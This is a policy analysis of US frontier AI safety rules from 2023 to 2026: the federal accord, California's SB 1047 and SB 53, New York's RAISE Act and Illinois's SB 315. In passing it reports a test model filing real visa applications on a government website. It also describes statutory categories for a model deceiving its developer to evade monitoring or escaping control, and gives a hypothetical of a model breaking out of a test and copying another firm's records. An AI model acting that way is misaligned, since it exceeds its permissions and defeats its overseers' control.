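Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to access systems without permission. An internal team would make sure this monitoring worked. The company would bring in an independent external reviewer and give its board an oversight role.

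The accord went further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, by asking companies to build a permanent system of supervision as well as test new models. But the companies remained in charge of that system. The Associated Press points out that they can limit what independent evaluators see, or stop using them, and that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

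On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the material released by then that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Clayton would run a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

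Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form but found the real one. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. Its leaders added that delayed notification would "not be tolerated", but Congress had passed no general statute that would let them punish a developer for staying silent.

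The detailed guidance that followed on October 16 was explicitly voluntary. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency asked developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, investigate causes, and share information about near misses as well as incidents. Hoefer argues that a candid report, by showing what failed and when the company knew, helps other developers prevent a repeat but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. Under a voluntary system, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to report less.

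The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It coordinates investigations and litigation involving AI, especially against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse it, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force may lead to more prosecutions under existing law, but it gives developers no new safety duty. In late November, a summary of *United States*, a guide to frontier AI rules by Baker McKenzie lawyer Tam, still described the federal approach as largely voluntary and the mandatory proposals in Congress as not yet law. By the start of December 2026, the accord had not led to any binding federal safety duty.

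### Whether the agreements bind in practice

Some lawyers nonetheless advise developers to take the agreements seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether to schedule releases to allow for the 30 days of government access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says participation "may become an industry norm". If so, the agreements could change what companies do even though nobody can enforce them.

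The federal government could put the most legal force behind testing through its purchasing. National Law Review argues that federal contracts turn policy into enforceable obligations, which then often spread through the market. An agency could, for example, refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested. The contract would bind a company that signed it, but a developer that did not sell to the government could ignore the requirement. In early May the administration was considering an order that might have tightened the standards for federal vendors, but the order Trump signed has no such provision.

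Reputation can give developers a reason to take part in testing even without a contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for federal review, and called the process "productive". He evidently thought that taking part reflected well on OpenAI. But this incentive depends on other people knowing who took part and what the testers found, and the 2026 framework lets everyone involved keep both secret. A company could skip the review, or do badly in it, without customers finding out. The 2024 reports put more pressure on developers because anyone could read that most of the jailbreaks tried on Claude had worked.

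A public promise can also create a legal risk under consumer protection law. National Law Review notes that the Federal Trade Commission already applies this law to companies' claims about AI, including claims about safety. If a developer advertised that it followed the accord when it did not, the commission might be able to treat that as deception. This would not apply to a developer that openly withdrew from the accord, because it would not have misled anyone.

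Finally, companies may cooperate because they fear stricter rules. The timing of the May agreements fits this explanation, since CAISI announced them while the administration was reportedly considering mandatory clearance. Skadden also thought the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. However, Google, Microsoft and xAI may have signed for other reasons, such as free access to government expertise on weapons. The threat also weakened once Trump had signed an order that disclaimed licensing, and by October he had ruled out federal AI regulation altogether. Fear is an even weaker explanation for companies that want rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that on November 30 the leaders of both companies again asked for tighter guardrails, citing their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases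 voluntarily.

The record since 2023 only partly supports skeptics who say that voluntary agreements lapse when the government loses interest. Testing continued, and more companies joined, under a president who had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office. But the companies had no need to maintain published results, stable leadership at CAISI, or terms that outsiders could read, and all three declined. Commerce could remove the announcement of its agreements, and CAISI could stop publishing reports, without asking Congress or repealing a rule. A developer could leave just as easily, and the public might not know unless the developer or the government disclosed it.

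## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the SB 53 that became law

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, while the federal reporting duty was still in force. He did so on February 7, 2024 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*), 100 days after President Biden signed his AI order and 12 days after the Commerce Department sent developers its mandatory survey. The version that the legislature passed shared the order's 10^26 threshold and its description of a large computing cluster. But Commerce had only asked companies for information, while SB 1047 would have required them to take precautions and forbidden them to release a model that remained too dangerous.

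### What SB 1047 would have required

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024. The Senate gave final approval the next day, 29 to 9, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations. If that price halved, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The cost test would therefore have kept the bill focused on big spenders as prices fell. The bill had no revenue test, so a startup with no sales would have had the same duties as Google if it spent enough on one model.

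A company would also have become a developer, with the full set of duties, if it spent more than $10 million *fine-tuning* a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency would have updated both computing thresholds every year.

The bill was meant to prevent *critical harm*, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The final category was "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and the courts would have had to decide which harms qualified.

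Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a *safety and security protocol*. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including whether someone could make the model dangerous by modifying it later. Its requirements had to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could request the full one.

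The developer also had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, and its protocol had to describe when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran on their own machines.

Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill, unlike the federal order, would have prohibited the developer from releasing the model or using it internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

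From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement for the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the state's auditing rules, thresholds and guidance. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer who used enough of it to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using.

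The Attorney General could have sued a developer for damages, including punitive damages, or asked a court to order it to comply. Most of a developer's duties were to take reasonable care, so it would not have been automatically liable for misuse of its model. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

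If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also have sought a civil penalty. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. If a developer failed to publish its protocol but the failure caused no such harm or threat, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order publication but could not have collected this penalty.

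### The argument for leaving it to Washington

Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, the open-source organization Mozilla and eight of California's House Democrats among the bill's opponents. One of the eight was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she rarely gave the state legislature her views on its bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

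In that letter, she objected mostly to the bill's content. She thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal requirements and that there was little evidence of mass-casualty risks. She also expected developers to stop releasing *open-source* models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be held liable for what others did with them. And she thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

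Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote *Setting the Record Straight* in response to a later letter from the eight members that made some of the same arguments. He pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the original developer's control and that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The final text supports him on the shutdown duty. A developer that runs its own model for customers can already withdraw it, so the bill would have added little to the risk that worried Lofgren. Her concern about liability was stronger, because a developer that released a model's weights would still have had to take reasonable care about what people could do with unmodified copies.

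On August 19, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly and argued that California should leave the subject to Congress (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They noted that they had fought to protect California's privacy laws and clean-air rules from federal preemption, but thought states should sometimes defer. They argued that the federal government would have to negotiate any international rules on AI, and that a state could not stop someone elsewhere from releasing a model that Californians could then download. To prevent AI-assisted weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.

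Two days later, OpenAI (2024) argued that regulation should come from the federal government. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to judge weapons risks and that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists. It also warned of a patchwork of state laws, although no state had yet enacted a frontier AI law. It thought states should concentrate on problems such as biased hiring software and deepfakes. On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce added that the bill would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

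The argument about expertise is the best of these. Federal weapons scientists have access to classified information that a California board would lack. But there was little federal law for a state bill to duplicate. OpenAI pointed to the White House's voluntary commitments, Biden's order and three bills in Congress that it supported. OpenAI said the bills would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research resources and strengthen the AI workforce. None of those aims required a developer to make its models safer. The reporting duty in Biden's order did bind some developers, but it ended five months after OpenAI's letter, when President Trump revoked the order.

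Wiener replied that California had often stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction" (Fortune, 2024), citing data privacy and social media. Gandhi told the House members to write a federal law if they thought states were the wrong place for these rules. Congress could displace California's statute whenever it wanted, and SB 1047 expressly gave way to any federal law that preempted it. This answers the claim that a state law would get in Congress's way, but not the members' other objection, that the bill itself was a bad one.

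### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it would have applied the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting.

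Newsom disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

Lofgren nonetheless welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a general statute on the subject.

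Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other, since the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also said that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He was right about restrictions, though the federal reporting duty was still in force.

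Newsom's objection to regulating models by size doesn't fully explain his veto of SB 1047. He had a reasonable point that small models can be dangerous too, and Biden's order had already set a lower threshold for biological models, but that is a reason to cover more models. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 threshold and kept its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. His demand for more evidence and less rigid rules fits better with that decision.

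### The working group and a second bill

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), its best-known members were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and drew on case studies to propose principles for legislation.

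The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on June 17. The report summarizes its approach as "trust but verify". Its main recommendations, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), were to base policy on evidence, require transparency, collect reports of adverse events and adjust the legal thresholds as the technology changes.

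Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. That was two months before the experts' draft and 13 days before Trump revoked Biden's order, so neither of California's bills began as a response to the end of the federal duty. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 on May 28, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Assembly amendments of September 5 added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, including the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

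*What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented SB 53 as enacting the working group's recommendations. The law follows them fairly closely on transparency and incident reports, and the legislature cited the group in its findings. On thresholds, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only make recommendations, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds by regulation. SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification, since it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its tests.

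### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to a developer that has started training a frontier model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if the run is unfinished. Covering unfinished runs closes a gap in the drafting of Biden's order.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it:

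- uses national, international and industry standards
- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces those risks
- reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- updates the framework
- protects unreleased model weights
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure that its staff follow these procedures
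- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight

It must review the framework at least once a year and keep the promises it makes there.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test any model that crosses an internal threshold for knowledge of biological weapons. A new model crosses the threshold, but the developer skips the tests because a competitor is about to launch. SB 53 does not require those tests, but the developer has still broken state law by ignoring its own framework. If it then claims to have followed the framework, it commits another violation, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

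The developer could have avoided the first violation by changing its framework before the launch. Because it has 30 days to publish and justify a new version, it could release the model first and explain the change afterward. It could also have written a vaguer framework from the start, since a promise to "consider" outside testing is very hard to break. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments, although a company that did so openly would have to defend the change to journalists, customers and its own staff.

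Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in the *system card*, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

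Under the act, letting even one outside company use a model counts as releasing it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore can't delay its report by starting with a small group of customers. It can redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

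A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, for example if a developer lets it write and run code on the company's own systems. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

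### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a short, plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

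SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident:

- *Tampering or theft.* Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and nobody has been hurt, the theft does not qualify.
- *Catastrophe.* There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This covers the disasters that the act is meant to prevent, including those that cause more than $1 billion in property damage without injuring anyone.
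- *Loss of control.* A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury". The act does not define loss of control.
- *Deception.* A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It doesn't count if the model did this in a test designed to provoke it.

Only SB 53's deception category includes near misses. Suppose a model breaks out of a test, enters another company's servers and copies its customer records, injuring nobody and causing far less than $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would probably have required a report if the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, because it covered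 models that acted autonomously without a user's request. It also covered the theft of model weights and serious failures of safety controls on the same condition, whether or not anyone was injured.

A narrow definition has some logic, because developers see a lot of odd behavior in testing and a small state office could not do much with thousands of reports. But aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a report filed only after a theft of model weights has killed someone is mostly useful for the investigation.

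Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. If only one or two companies report anything in a year, the office may find it difficult to say much without revealing who they were.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is ignoring its framework, so the law relies heavily on employees to report violations. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix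 the problem.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to share it with that director.

An employee who faces retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A court can block the retaliation during the case and can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Unlike the act's civil penalties, these rules also apply to small frontier developers.

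The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 1047 would have protected employees in any role, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing these risks.

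The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a false or misleading statement the act forbids. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company skips a promised test on four models, a court might find one violation or four.

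### Federal standards and local rules

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to address catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard doesn't have to report to California as well, unless the federal standard requires that.

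Unlike preemption, this arrangement leaves the decision with the state and the developer. It can also make voluntary federal guidance legally binding. If California designated such guidance, a developer that had declared it would follow the guidance would violate state law by failing to do so. The developer could later withdraw its declaration, but California's ordinary reporting duty would then apply again. The office must cancel the designation if the federal standard becomes weaker than the act allows.

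This option covers only incident reports, so a developer can't use it to avoid publishing a safety framework or a transparency report. The act also doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

California gave its own cities and counties much less freedom than it claimed for itself. It banned local rules for frontier developers, including any adopted in the nine months before Newsom signed the act. The state protected developers from a mix of differing local rules while rejecting the companies' view that state laws would create the same problem nationally. These positions are compatible because cities get their powers from the state, while states don't get theirs from Congress, but the practical worry about conflicting rules is the same.

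### What the second bill left out

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two bills, which is true of most of its provisions.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
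| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety document | Must be good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Must address ten topics; the company chooses the substance |
| Release of a model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed if the company publishes its report and follows its framework |
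| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; few near misses |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
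| Other remedies for the Attorney General | Damages and court orders | None in the act |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing Office of Emergency Services and Department of Technology |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must identify large customers | No duty |

The most important provision of SB 1047 that the legislature left out of SB 53 was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had followed its own protocol, whereas under SB 53 a court can consider only whether the company did what it had promised and told the truth about it.

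SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because a large developer that fails to publish its framework faces a penalty even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047's penalties for developers mostly depended on actual harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 is therefore easier to enforce when there has been no disaster, though SB 1047 would have exposed a developer to far larger penalties after one.

Some of the reductions came late in SB 53's passage. According to the same legislative analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and added the ban on local rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states.

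Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53 and predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, published about a month after the law took effect.

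## How the California model spread to other states, and where it was stopped

By December 2026, New York and Illinois had passed laws that copy much of California's SB 53 word for word and add duties that California left out. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators in several Republican-led states introduced similar bills in 2026, but these stalled or were narrowed under pressure from the White House.

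### New York adds registration and a regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The rewrite replaced much of the text with language from California's law and dropped a test that had limited the act to models costing more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

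The final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Its main addition to California's duties is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and three contacts for officials. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model gets a new owner.

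Registration is weaker than a safety license because the required details have nothing to do with how safe a model is, and the act doesn't say that officials may turn a developer away because its model is dangerous. If a company fails to file, officials can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Registration is more useful for showing whom the law covers, since the state must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

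A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers, will run the scheme. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, it can write rules that add to what developers must report or publish, without another vote in the legislature. Examples in the act include follow-up information after an incident and copies of developers' safety frameworks.

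New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has, so a company can't delay its report by keeping its investigation open. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. But New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so its regulator will learn about the same small set of events, only sooner.

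The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers face these penalties, and private citizens can't sue under the act.

Two smaller changes in wording could matter in court. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, while RAISE requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. That gives New York's Attorney General a slightly better argument against a framework that is too vague to violate. RAISE also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which should make it harder for a challenger to argue that the state is regulating business elsewhere.

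New York's act is weaker than California's in that it has no whistleblower protections of its own. An employee who reports a violation would have to rely on other laws.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists Republican cosponsors in both chambers. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

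Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, its penalties and most of its registration scheme, though developers in Illinois must renew their registration every year. It also adopted California's whistleblower protections. It was the first state to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Advocates had wanted audits in the earlier laws, but the requirement was cut from both (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

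The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. Each year, the developer hires an auditor with experience of using experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.
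3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

In the earlier example, a developer promises outside tests for biological weapons knowledge and then skips them to beat a competitor. In California, the Attorney General might never find out unless an employee comes forward. In Illinois, the auditor would have to describe the skipped tests if they were a material deviation, and the developer would have to publish that description, except for any redactions it could justify. A bad audit result carries no penalty, but the audit could give the Illinois Attorney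 General evidence for a case against the developer for breaking its own framework.

The auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, though, so a company could get a clean report by following a lax one. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, so the developer and its lawyers will initially decide what officials see.

Illinois's framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. MultiState points out that this leaves about a year and a half from the signing to build the auditing expertise needed.

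SB 315 also lets a developer comply by meeting an approved federal standard. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, and New York still requires a copy of each report. In Illinois, meeting the federal standard can satisfy the whole act, but only if the standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's own. No binding federal rule required such audits in 2026, so for now the option has no practical use.

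### California sets standards for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside verification. One of them, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI systems. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies that pay it, and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

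CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill would set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute.

SB 813 explicitly doesn't require developers to hire auditors, but it gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, having had an audit to a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

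Illinois will require frontier developers to use auditors but won't vet those auditors in advance, whereas California will vet auditors without making their use mandatory. A developer could use a vetted auditor for its Illinois audit by hiring an organization that California has designated, although neither law requires this.

Sen. Jerry McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that Newsom wanted "sustained action from every level of government".

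The table marks each duty as new in the state that first enacted it.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Ten topics, since January 2026 | Same topics, from January 2027 | Same topics, from January 2028 |
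| Transparency report for each new model | Yes | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Incidents with imminent danger | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | New: 72 hours | 72 hours |
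| Registration and fees | None | New: renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Regulator can add reporting duties by rule | No | New: yes | No general power |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | New: every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | New: $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

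### How the White House stopped bills in Utah and Tennessee

Utah's HB 286 came from Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the state House who used to work at Google. It would have applied to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and, if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably use, a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill set a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents to the state and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million.

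A House committee approved the bill without dissent. White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over about two weeks, urging him not to move it forward. They offered no changes that would have made it acceptable to them, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). On February 12, 2026, the White House's intergovernmental affairs office told Kirk Cullimore Jr., the majority leader of the Utah Senate, in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The bill died in the Senate.

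The Next Web concludes that the White House killed the bill. Broadband Breakfast says the White House helped stop it, which is a safer reading because at least one Utah senator, Dan McCay, had his own objection. He reportedly said the bill would have driven Utah out of the business of AI innovation. The letter probably still made a difference, since the bill had met no opposition in committee and the White House sent its objection directly to the Senate majority leader. Fiefia replied that defending states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican was in power. He will join the state Senate in 2027.

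In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager, also a Republican, sponsored SB 2171, which covered both frontier models and *companion chatbots*, which simulate a friend or partner. On March 24 he promoted the bill to the state Senate's Judiciary Committee as a way to protect children. Two weeks later, he told another committee that he supported an amendment removing the frontier model rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention and reports that frontier bills in Nebraska and Florida also stalled or changed after federal pressure.

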